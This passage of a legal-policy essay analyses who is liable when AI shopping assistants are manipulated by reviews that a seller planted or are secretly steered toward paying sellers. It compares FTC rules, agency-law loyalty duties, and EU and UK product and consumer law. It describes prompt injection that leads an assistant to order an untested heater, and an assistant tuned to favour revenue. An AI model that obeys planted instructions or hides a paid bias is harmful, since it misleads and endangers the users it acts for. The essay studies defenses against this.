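The FTC's telemarketing rule is stricter because it expressly covers anyone who gives a telemarketer substantial help while "consciously" avoiding knowledge of the fraud. Section 5 has no such language, and the telemarketing rule would not apply to a heater that an assistant found online.

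### Refunds are harder to obtain than orders

Even a strong case against the provider might not produce refunds. The district court ordered LeadClick to give up the $11.9 million that LeanSpa had paid it, but the Supreme Court later held in *AMG* that the provision behind that order does not authorize such awards. The FTC can still seek money directly under the rule on fake reviews, but that rule is aimed at people who write, buy or sell fake reviews and would not normally cover a provider whose assistant only read them.

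That leaves a slower procedure. As DLA Piper explains, the FTC must win a final order against the practice through its own administrative process before it can sue for money in federal court. There, it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The provider that ignored the rival's warning might meet that standard, but a merely careless one would not. A first violation of Section 5 also generally carries no fine.

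In practice the agency gets money when defendants settle. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each. The FTC intends to use the money to compensate CMG's customers. A provider confident of winning would have less reason to settle. In April 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to restore the power the agency lost in *AMG*, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

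Victims did not recover much under the old law either. LeanSpa's owners allegedly took more than $25 million from consumers, and the FTC returned a little over $3.7 million, or about 15% of that. LeadClick had stopped operating in 2011. Its parent company had collected $4.1 million from it, but the appeals court let the parent keep the money because it repaid a genuine debt. A large AI provider would have the money to pay.

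A buyer in Connecticut could use the LeadClick rule under state law against a provider that had ignored a warning, without waiting for the FTC. Connecticut had sued alongside the FTC under its own consumer statute, which also lets consumers sue, and the Second Circuit applied the same analysis to both laws. The provider could still raise Section 230 and the arbitration clause in its terms.

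## What if the provider itself tilts the recommendation?

In the paid-placement version of the heater case, the seller pays the provider $5 for each heater sold, and the provider has set up the assistant to favor sellers who pay. Without anyone deceiving it, the assistant then tells the user that the untested heater is the best one under $60. The provider cannot plead ignorance, because it made the deal. Section 230 offers it little protection, since the user is complaining about the provider's own deal and its failure to disclose it. The law on hidden payments is fairly clear, but it mostly requires disclosure, which may do little for people who let software choose for them.

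### How assistants earn money from shopping

A provider can sell advertising next to an answer, charge sellers a fee on purchases or sell its own goods.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said the ads would be labeled, appear below the answer, and not influence it. The same month, Google announced a test that lets advertisers offer a discount in AI Mode, its conversational search, to people who seem ready to buy. Anthropic said in February that Claude would carry no ads, because an assistant that depends on them would have an incentive to look for something to sell, for example, to a user who mentions trouble sleeping.

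Fees on purchases are harder to keep separate from the answer. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases, but it charged merchants a small fee for sales through Instant Checkout, a buying feature launched in September 2025. OpenAI said then that product results were unsponsored. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. This may simply have been for convenience, but it also favored merchants who paid the fee. Meta will face the same temptation to favor paying merchants if it starts charging businesses for sales that Muse helps complete.

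A percentage fee can tilt recommendations even if every seller pays the same rate. At 5%, the provider earns $2.40 on a $48 heater and $3.00 on a $60 one. If the provider tests several versions of the assistant and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it may end up with one that favors expensive heaters, even if nobody intended that.

Amazon has all these interests. It sells advertising in its search results, charges independent sellers a percentage of each sale, and sells its own goods in competition with them. It therefore profits from almost anything a user of its assistant buys there, but more from some purchases than from others.

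### Search engines, headphones and student loans

Web search has raised the same problem. In 2002, after a consumer group complained that some search engines mixed paid results with ordinary ones, FTC staff told search companies to distinguish the two. The staff wrote again in June 2013 because the labels had become harder to notice. They reasoned that people ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so ranking them by payment without a clear label can deceive. They also wrote that voice assistants should disclose paid results out loud, and that they expected the same principle to apply to future forms of search.

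The letters are staff guidance and do not bind courts. Still, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), who oppose a larger role for the FTC, cite the 2013 letter in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank. They agree that an AI's product advice may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest.

Paid-placement labels suit a search page better than an assistant. A page with ten results can mark two as paid and leave the rest unmarked. An assistant that recommends a single heater would have to mark the whole recommendation as paid, and few users would then want it.

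The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how Section 5 applies to testimonials and reviews, deal with this more directly. An endorser must disclose a connection to the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect the connection. The disclosure must be hard to miss, and online it should be unavoidable. The FTC had celebrities and influencers in mind, so a provider could argue that software is not an endorser, but since 2023 the definition has included endorsers that only appear to be a person, group or institution.

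One example in the Guides closely resembles the heater case. A website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC considers those rankings deceptive whether or not the website claims to be independent, and both the website and the manufacturer may be liable. A notice that the website accepts payments from manufacturers does not help, because the payments determine the order. If the website earns commissions through its links but does not sell positions, it only has to disclose the commissions clearly.

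The provider in the heater case sold a position in its ranking. A line under the answer saying "we may earn a commission" would not be enough, because it suggests that the money did not affect the ranking. The same line would probably be adequate for a provider that collects an equal fee on every heater and ranks them without regard to the fee.

The FTC enforced this principle against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the agency's 2020 complaint, LendEDU advertised its information as objective and unbiased while selling higher rankings and ratings to the companies it compared. The FTC also alleged that 111 of 126 reviews of LendEDU on another site came from employees, their families and friends, or other people connected with the company. LendEDU settled for $350,000 without a trial, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, but a court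 would probably have accepted it because it is an ordinary deception claim.

Users can also sue more easily here than when an outsider plants text. In the paid version, the user reads the misleading words, "the best heater under $60," and relies on them, so the reasonable-consumer test in New York's statute is not hard to meet. A company that favors its own products also risks FTC action. If a court treated a store's assistant like a company-controlled site that poses as an independent reviewer, the FTC could seek refunds and penalties directly under the rule on fake reviews.

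### The FTC's proposed policy statement

In July 2026 the FTC published a proposal that would extend these ideas to everything an AI system is designed to do. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) came out of an executive order directing the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. Its argument has five steps:

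1. AI companies have represented, in so many words or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue accuracy and whatever they asked for.
3. A company that deliberately steers the output toward some other objective, without disclosing it, is likely to deceive them.
4. The company's motive makes no difference.
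5. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what consumers expect.

For the first step, the FTC relied on AI companies' advertising. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion." For the second, it cited a figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI output without checking it.

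The FTC objects to a system having a "hidden agenda," but it does not expect accuracy to be the system's only aim. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes a passage saying that users may want a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity and clarity, or to put entertainment first.

A company cannot bury the disclosure in its terms of service. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, reports that showing a notice once and then leaving it in the fine print is unlikely to be enough. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice has to be. By that measure, a shopping assistant that ranks products by payment would need a notice on every recommendation.

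The proposal is not law. Two commissioners voted for it and none against, and the public had until July 31 to comment. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version as of early December. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to apply Section 5.

### Does it cover commercial steering, errors and outsiders?

The examples are all political. The main one is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it asked for the public's experiences with "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and did not mention shopping.

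The FTC's reasoning is broader than its examples. The FTC refers to steering toward "unexpected objectives," and it would apply the same rule "whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else." A user who asks for the best heater under $60 does not expect the assistant to pursue the seller's $5. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to FTC chair Lina Khan, draws the same conclusion in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, listing product recommendations that serve advertisers among the practices the theory would cover. As drafted, the proposal therefore covers paid placement, though it adds little to the LendEDU theory. It would matter more in subtler cases, such as a provider tuning an assistant to favor expensive products without taking money from any particular seller.

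It does not cover plain errors. A footnote separates deliberate design from hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of their technical limits. A provider whose assistant misreads a safety certificate could still face a claim for negligence or a claim over its advertising.

The theory also does not cover manipulation by outsiders, because the provider did not choose the seller's objective. A user might argue that a provider has made a design choice if it keeps a model that it knows follows half of all planted instructions. But the FTC infers only a promise to do as well as "technological and resource constraints" permit, and a provider could say that a better model cost too much.

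The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, asked the FTC to fill part of this gap. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) raises the concern that governments such as those of China, Russia and Iran publish large amounts of free material that AI systems then learn from or retrieve. FDD wants companies to keep records of their main data sources and to tell users when an answer relies heavily on a hostile state's media. It compares this to the Endorsement Guides, because in both cases the audience does not know that someone with an interest is behind the advice.

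The comparison applies equally well to a heater seller who writes reviews, although FDD did not ask for that. But a company can only disclose influence it has noticed. FDD cites a study in which researchers planted bad data and AI systems drew false conclusions in about half of 450 trials, while detecting the manipulation in only 6%. A more workable rule would require the assistant to disclose where its evidence came from. For example, the assistant could say, "I found the safety claim only in customer reviews on the seller's own listing," even if the provider did not know that anyone had lied.

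### What the critics say

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They mainly object that the First Amendment does not let the government judge whether speech is accurate enough. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and requiring any paper with an undisclosed slant to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They also deny that there is a neutral model for a company to depart from. A newly trained model has little practical use until its developer teaches it which answers people prefer, and that teaching involves judgment throughout.

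Both points are much weaker as objections to a rule about payments than to a rule about ideology. Whether a seller paid $5 for a position is a matter of fact, and the groups accept that the government may be able to require companies to disclose plain facts about a commercial product. One of their alternatives is to publish system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. That would expose an instruction to favor a named seller, but not a preference the company had trained into the model or built into the software that ranks the products.

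Szóka and colleagues object to the fourth step, that motive makes no difference. They argue that the FTC's power over speech is limited to commercial speech, and that an economic motive is one of the things that makes speech commercial. If they are right, the FTC has its priorities backwards, because it has more authority over the paid steering it barely mentioned than over the ideological steering it wrote about.

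Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, supports parts of the proposal but thinks the agency did not provide the evidence it needed. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he points out that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery and that different companies have promised different things. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI output, but not what they believe about how companies design it. He would require surveys or similar proof for each company. He also thinks the FTC applies its principle selectively. An undisclosed safety rule that blocks a request also steers the user away from what they wanted, yet the FTC exempts some of these refusals without explaining why.

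The demand for evidence is reasonable, and the FTC could probably meet it in a shopping case. It could show two groups of people the same recommendation, include a payment notice for only one group, and ask both how much they trust it. Sayyed also suggests limiting the theory to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. Someone could verify whether a payment changed a ranking, but might not be able to verify whether a heater was really the "best."

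Moriarty raises a further legal problem. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC declined to treat a company's mere silence as deceptive, because every product has some undisclosed flaw. The agency relied on unfairness instead. A provider whose assistant orders the heater without comment could cite that decision in its defense. The decision would not help much if the assistant had called the heater the best, because the hidden payment makes that statement misleading.

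The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects mainly to the FTC's claim that Section 5 can override state AI laws. EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can override those laws, and that companies do not deceive consumers by obeying the law, because consumers expect them to. The outcome matters for shoppers because states may regulate assistants before Congress does. A state law requiring assistants to put the user first would hardly conflict with Section 5 even on the FTC's view, since it would require what the agency thinks consumers already expect.

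### What a human shopper would owe

Agency law, by contrast, assumes that a person who acts for someone else should not have a competing interest unless the client agrees to it.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with their relationship. The agent may not take a benefit from the other party to a transaction, act for that party, or secretly be that party. The principal can consent to such conduct, but only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. The consent must also cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction that both could expect. A terms-of-service clause that the provider "may receive compensation from partners" would probably not meet that standard.

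The remedies are stronger too. In *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), a buyer hired an agent to investigate a business that operated jukeboxes. The agent checked it carelessly, repeated the sellers' false figures and secretly accepted $2,000 from them. The buyer canceled the purchase and recovered most of his money from the sellers. Minnesota's highest court still made the agent hand over the $2,000, because an agent may not keep a secret profit even if the client lost nothing. If the same rule applied to the provider in the heater example, it would owe its users $5 per sale, or $50,000 for 10,000 heaters, even if every heater worked.

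It is uncertain whether the rule does apply, because a court would first have to accept that the provider is the user's agent.

Some scholars would create the duty by statute instead of waiting for courts to recognize one. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies that hold people's personal information should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who also know more about their clients than their clients know about them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 barring companies from designing their products against the interests of the people who trust them. Both proposals began with privacy, but they fit a shopping assistant better than a social network because the assistant's purpose is to act for the user.

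In the best-known reply, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising cannot also be loyal to the users whose attention it sells. A duty of loyalty would then either forbid the business or mean very little. This objection is serious for a company funded by paid placement but weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions. A legislature might also reasonably want the duty to make paid placement a harder business to run than subscriptions.

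A court does not need to identify the best heater to enforce a duty of loyalty, even though one user wants the cheapest and another the quietest. It only has to decide whether the provider's own interest affected the choice. One could test that in the same way as planted text, by comparing the assistant's recommendations with and without the payment in the system. Outsiders cannot run this test, so the duty would need a regulator or auditor with access to the provider's system.

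### Why a label may not be enough

Suppose the provider does everything the FTC asks and puts "The seller paid for this recommendation" next to the heater. The user now knows the advice is biased, but not by how much or which heater the assistant would have chosen without the payment. The sensible response is to redo the comparison, which is the work the user wanted to avoid.

People also respond to such warnings less than one might hope. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated further, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company that discloses its AI assistant's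 paid recommendations might likewise feel free to push those products harder.

A label is least useful when the assistant buys without asking. If the user has authorized it to spend up to $60 on household goods, they may not read anything before the order goes through. The provider could ask for consent once, when the user sets the budget, but under the FTC's standard, a notice that appears once and then disappears is unlikely to be adequate.

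Mortgage law offers a model that goes beyond disclosure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders often paid brokers more for putting borrowers into expensive loans. Federal rules now forbid basing a broker's pay on the loan's terms. They also forbid steering a borrower to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless that loan is in the borrower's interest. A broker can satisfy the second rule by showing the borrower suitable options from a significant number of lenders, including the loan with the lowest interest rate and the one with the lowest fees.

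Shopping assistants could follow a similar rule. The provider could charge every seller the same flat fee, so that it earned no more from a $60 heater than from a $48 one. The assistant would also have to show the cheapest certified heater next to its own choice. Sellers who refused to pay the fee would still be at a disadvantage unless the provider kept fees out of the ranking. The rule might also lead the provider to charge a subscription that some users could not afford, because giving up $5 on each of a user's 20 purchases a year would lose it $100.

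A duty of loyalty would not have prevented the original heater purchase. That provider had no deal with the seller and wanted only a satisfied user, but its assistant still ordered the untested heater. An agent's separate duty of care would cover that failure.

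## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom divide responsibility?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and requires a company whose defective product injures someone to compensate them in full, even if an outsider helped to cause the injury. Both points remain unsettled in American courts. Member states must put the directive into effect by December 9, 2026. It would greatly help the burned user in outcome B, but it gives nothing to the user who lost only $48. That user has to rely on consumer law, which offers more in Europe than in the United States. The United Kingdom has mostly kept an older product law, but its consumer regulator can fine companies without going to court.

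### Which products and which countries

An EU directive requires the 27 member states to change their own laws. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the new directive, as corrected, covers products that companies put on the market after December 8. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers any software.

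Most assistants in use today were on the market before that date. An old product becomes a new one if someone substantially modifies it, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create, change or worsen a hazard. A 2027 update that lets a chat assistant buy electrical goods would arguably qualify. An update that only makes the assistant harder to manipulate would not, because it reduces the risk.

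In June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft bills to implement the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the injured person can sometimes sue the state for being late. For the first year or so, the burned user's rights may therefore depend a good deal on the country they live in.

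### When is an easily manipulated assistant defective?

The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers. It also covers a free assistant if a company supplies it commercially. Both the developer of an AI system and a company that puts its own name on the product count as manufacturers. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial shopping tool is responsible for the software's defects.

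A provider would reply that information is not a product, and the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, confirm this. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The heater's buyer would have to answer as plaintiffs have in the United States, by blaming the software for following a stranger's instructions rather than blaming the advice itself. That answer is convincing if the assistant followed a planted instruction, but the provider has the better argument if the assistant accurately reported a false review.

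A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Safety is different from fitness for use, so an assistant is not defective merely because it picks an overpriced heater. An assistant that orders an untested electrical appliance because a review contained instructions to do so is more dangerous. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital that a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective, and prompt injection fits that description well.

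Unlike the American Restatement, the directive does not require the user to identify a reasonable alternative design. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The large differences that Louck and colleagues found between models would therefore help show what the public can expect, but would not be enough to win the case. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not protect the provider from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

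### Evidence and presumptions

The user must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Two rules make this easier.

Once the user has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within reasonable limits. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. This is a big change in many European countries, though American plaintiffs already have broad access to their opponents' documents. However, a provider that never recorded what its assistant read has no record of it to disclose, and the court presumes a defect from missing logs only if the law required the product to keep them.

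The second rule applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The user then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court presumes that defect or link unless the provider disproves it. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

In the earlier hypothetical test, the planted text accounted for about 71% of the bad picks. That is enough for an American court but might not be enough in countries whose judges demand a high degree of probability. Under the directive, it should be enough in those countries too. In the weaker version of the test, where the text accounted for only a third of the bad picks, the user would probably lose everywhere. On causation, the directive therefore does little more than bring European courts to roughly the American standard.

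### The $30,000 fire

If the court finds that the assistant was defective and that the defect led to the fire, the provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming the manipulator. The European Parliament and Council give a very similar example, in which a third party exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability.

Only the victim's own carelessness reduces the award. If the court assigned the user 10% of the fault for leaving the heater next to a curtain, as the jury did in the earlier example, the provider would owe $27,000. The developer would owe the same $27,000 if its model was a defective component, and the user could collect it from either company. The two companies could then divide the cost between themselves and try to recover it from the seller and the marketing firm.

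The provider's terms of service would not protect it, because the directive voids any clause that limits or excludes this liability. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than by what the provider knew. That defense would fail here because companies have been publishing their own figures on prompt injection for years. Manufacturers can usually also escape liability for a defect that arose after they sold the product, but not if it lies in software they still control, as a provider does when it updates its assistant every month.

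The user could also claim for the defective heater itself. The directive lists the businesses that are liable for it in a set order, so that the victim can normally find one in the EU:

- The manufacturer is liable first.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized EU representative are liable as well.
- If neither of those exists, the liability extends to a fulfillment company, meaning one that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.
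- If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

This rule settles by statute the question that divided American courts in *Bolger* and similar cases. If a foreign seller with no importer or representative keeps its heaters in Amazon's European warehouses and Amazon ships them, Amazon is liable when a defective heater causes a fire.

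A marketplace that only displays the listing is liable only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, is the supplier. Even then, it is treated like a distributor and avoids liability if it names a responsible business in the EU in time.

The directive does not help users in outcome A. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the loss of personal data, but not pure economic loss. A user whose heater doesn't heat therefore has no claim under the directive against anyone.

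### Is an assistant a hosting service?

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosting services from liability, but the protection is more limited than Section 230's. A hosting service, which stores information at the request of the person who provided it, is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or it loses the protection. For damages claims, being aware of facts that make the illegality obvious counts as knowing.

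A marketplace that displays the heater's reviews is plainly a hosting service, but an assistant that reads them probably is not, because the seller never asked the assistant's provider to store anything and the provider's own software wrote the recommendation. The assistant may host a user's uploaded files or saved conversations, but those did not mislead the user. In January 2026, a council that advises the German government on consumer policy considered it still unclear how far the act covers AI commerce (SVRV, *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

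Even a hosting service can lose the exemption by taking too active a part. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace is not exempt if it promotes sellers' offers or improves their presentation. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that automatic recommendations alone did not make YouTube an active participant. An assistant that chooses one heater and explains in its own words why the user should buy it takes a much more active part than YouTube did by suggesting videos.

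The act also withdraws the exemption in consumer law from a platform that lets people buy from traders if an average consumer would believe the platform was the supplier, whatever the terms of service state. If an assistant displays "I've ordered your heater" and the seller's name appears nowhere, many people would think they had bought it from the provider. The Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in *Wathelet* (2016) to a garage that sold a used car without properly telling the buyer that it belonged to a private individual. After the engine failed, the court ruled that the garage could be treated as the seller. By analogy, a provider that hides who the seller is could owe the buyer a refund for a broken heater, which would cover the $48.

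A company that loses the exemption is liable only if the court finds that it broke some other law, as in American cases where Section 230 does not apply.

### Misleading people without meaning to

That other law is often the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains in its introduction. The directive prohibits practices that mislead an average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made, and it bans some practices outright, including fake reviews. The seller and the marketing firm therefore broke the law as soon as they posted the reviews, whether or not a machine can be an average consumer.

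The rules also ban showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position. Ranking covers any relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so an assistant that names a single heater is very likely ranking it. A provider that secretly takes $5 per heater would break a specific rule, whereas the FTC would have to rely on its general ban on deception.

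The most relevant case for a provider that is itself deceived is *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013). An Austrian company that organized ski trips for British school groups told customers that certain hotels were available only through its brochure. The hotels had promised this but broke the promise. The Court of Justice held that the false statement was a misleading practice even if the company had taken all reasonable care. A provider whose assistant writes that the heater "passed a safety test" would be in much the same position.

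But the ski company was selling its own trips. In *RLvS* (2013), the court held that the directive did not apply to a free newspaper that had failed to label sponsored articles properly, because the publisher was not promoting its own product. A provider could argue that it resembles the newspaper if it earns nothing from sellers, but not if it collects a commission on the heater.

Stating that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check is a banned practice. An assistant that writes "customers report that it passed a safety test" has arguably made that statement about unchecked reviews. In the United States, by contrast, the same wording improves the provider's chance of immunity.

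Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices a remedy, including compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. This could cover the user who paid $48 for a heater worth $20. But each state sets the conditions. Germany, for example, awards damages only if the trader acted intentionally or carelessly, which reduces the protection consumers get from *CHS*. Under a separate directive, consumer organizations can sue on behalf of a group of buyers, so 10,000 buyers with small losses would not each have to sue.

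### A withdrawn directive and a new proposal

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over an AI company's carelessness rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it later that year.

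Negligence law therefore still differs from country to country, and the difference affects outcome A most. French law compensates any loss that someone's fault causes, so a user in Lyon could in principle recover the $48 from a careless provider. German negligence law generally does not cover purely financial loss, so a user in Cologne would need to rely on a contract or a more specific rule. The withdrawn directive would have left this difference in place because it dealt with proof, not with which losses can be recovered.

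The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, deals with shopping agents directly. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair practices with a regulation that applies in every member state without national legislation. Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*).

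Article 26 applies to companies that offer consumers software capable of making contracts without human intervention. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that an assistant remains covered even if its user approves every purchase. On first use, the user would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet certain criteria, such as a price limit, or none. Before asking for confirmation, the assistant would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

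If the provider receives any payment for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, it must disclose this and ask for confirmation even if the user has switched confirmations off. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the effect as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted." An assistant funded by subscriptions could buy household goods without asking, while one that earns $5 per heater would have to ask every time. This goes further than the FTC's approach because it requires the user's confirmation as well as disclosure.

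Like a duty of loyalty, the conflict rule would not have prevented the original heater purchase. The price and the seller's name would not have revealed the planted review either. The proposal also has a general ban on online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but it is an awkward fit for text aimed at software. *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, a paper that the Brussels think tank CERRE published before the proposal, recommends building consumer protections into the technical protocols that assistants use to shop. That would work for disclosures and refunds, but protocols alone would miss a manipulated choice of product, just as the payment checks that Louck and colleagues tested did.

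Breaking the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and Busch and colleagues' article cites a timetable under which the act is expected to take full effect by 2030 at the latest.

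### The British regulator

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive, still governs product liability in Great Britain. The act defines a product as goods or electricity, and courts have not settled whether software used online qualifies. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has been reviewing the act since 2025. Northern Ireland must adopt the new directive by the same December deadline as EU member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. An AI assistant could therefore count as a product in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

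British consumer law is more up to date. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, prohibits misleading statements and omissions. An omission is misleading if a business leaves out or hides information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, and this is likely to change the decision. Hiding the $5 payment for the heater would surely count. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the act, applied similar rules to six hotel booking sites, including Booking.com and Expedia. All six agreed to tell customers when commissions affected the order of search results.

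Even without a payment, the CMA could argue that the assistant left out something important. A user might well reject the heater if they knew that the only evidence of its safety came from reviews on the seller's own listing. The CMA could argue more directly from the act's ban on publishing reviews, or information derived from or influenced by reviews, without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fake ones. An assistant's recommendation is influenced by the reviews it reads, and publishing includes making information available by any means. If this reading is right, Britain already has something close to a duty to protect shopping assistants from planted reviews. No court seems to have considered the question, and Parliament was probably thinking of star ratings.

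"If an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible," according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026). The act applies to an agent's actions in the same way as to an employee's, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The CMA expects businesses to disclose their use of AI clearly, train and test their agents, monitor them and fix problems promptly, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains.

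The guidance is not binding, and the CMA wrote it mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers. The principle clearly applies to a shop's own assistant. It should also apply to an independent provider, which deals with its users through an agent too, but the guidance doesn't settle what happens when an outsider has manipulated the agent. A provider that had tested its assistant against planted text and fixed the weaknesses it found would be in a much better position than one that had done neither.

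The CMA can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its annual global turnover, as Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) notes. It can also order the company to compensate customers. The company can appeal to a court. The FTC has no comparable power under Section 5. The CMA opened its first eight investigations under the new powers in November 2025, into matters such as hidden fees and pressure selling, and none concerned AI agents.

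### The heater case in Florida, Germany and England

Suppose the seller and the marketing firm in outcome B have vanished. In Florida, the provider would pay only its own share of $4,500, and only if the user proved a defect or carelessness. In Germany, under the new directive, it could owe $27,000 even if it had not been careless. In England, the user would probably have to prove carelessness, because the assistant may not be a product. But English courts let a victim collect the full amount from any one of the parties that caused the same damage, so a careless provider could also owe $27,000 there.

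Users are also more likely to reach a court in Europe than in the United States, where many have agreed to arbitrate individually and accept a cap on damages. EU law lists compulsory arbitration among the terms that courts may strike down as unfair to consumers, and in England such a clause is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. Neither system lets a company cap its liability for negligently injuring a consumer.

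The last difference is how the law treats a marketplace that ignores a warning. In the earlier example, a rival heater maker reported the planted reviews after 4,000 sales, and 6,000 more followed. If the rival had sent its report to the marketplace, Section 230 would probably protect the marketplace from the later buyers' claims in the United States, even if it had ignored the report. In the EU, a marketplace that ignored a clear report would lose its exemption for those 6,000 sales, and Britain has kept a similar rule from its EU membership. The buyers would still need a national law that made the marketplace liable.

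## What would each liability rule lead AI providers to do?

A provider that expects to pay $27,000 for a fire has more reason to prevent it than one that expects to pay $4,500 or nothing. The economic theory of accident law implies that strict liability and negligence would both lead providers to install sensible defenses against manipulation, but only if far more victims get paid than seems likely today. Other rules mostly encourage different measures, such as approval screens, and one can reward a provider for not looking for manipulation.

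### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

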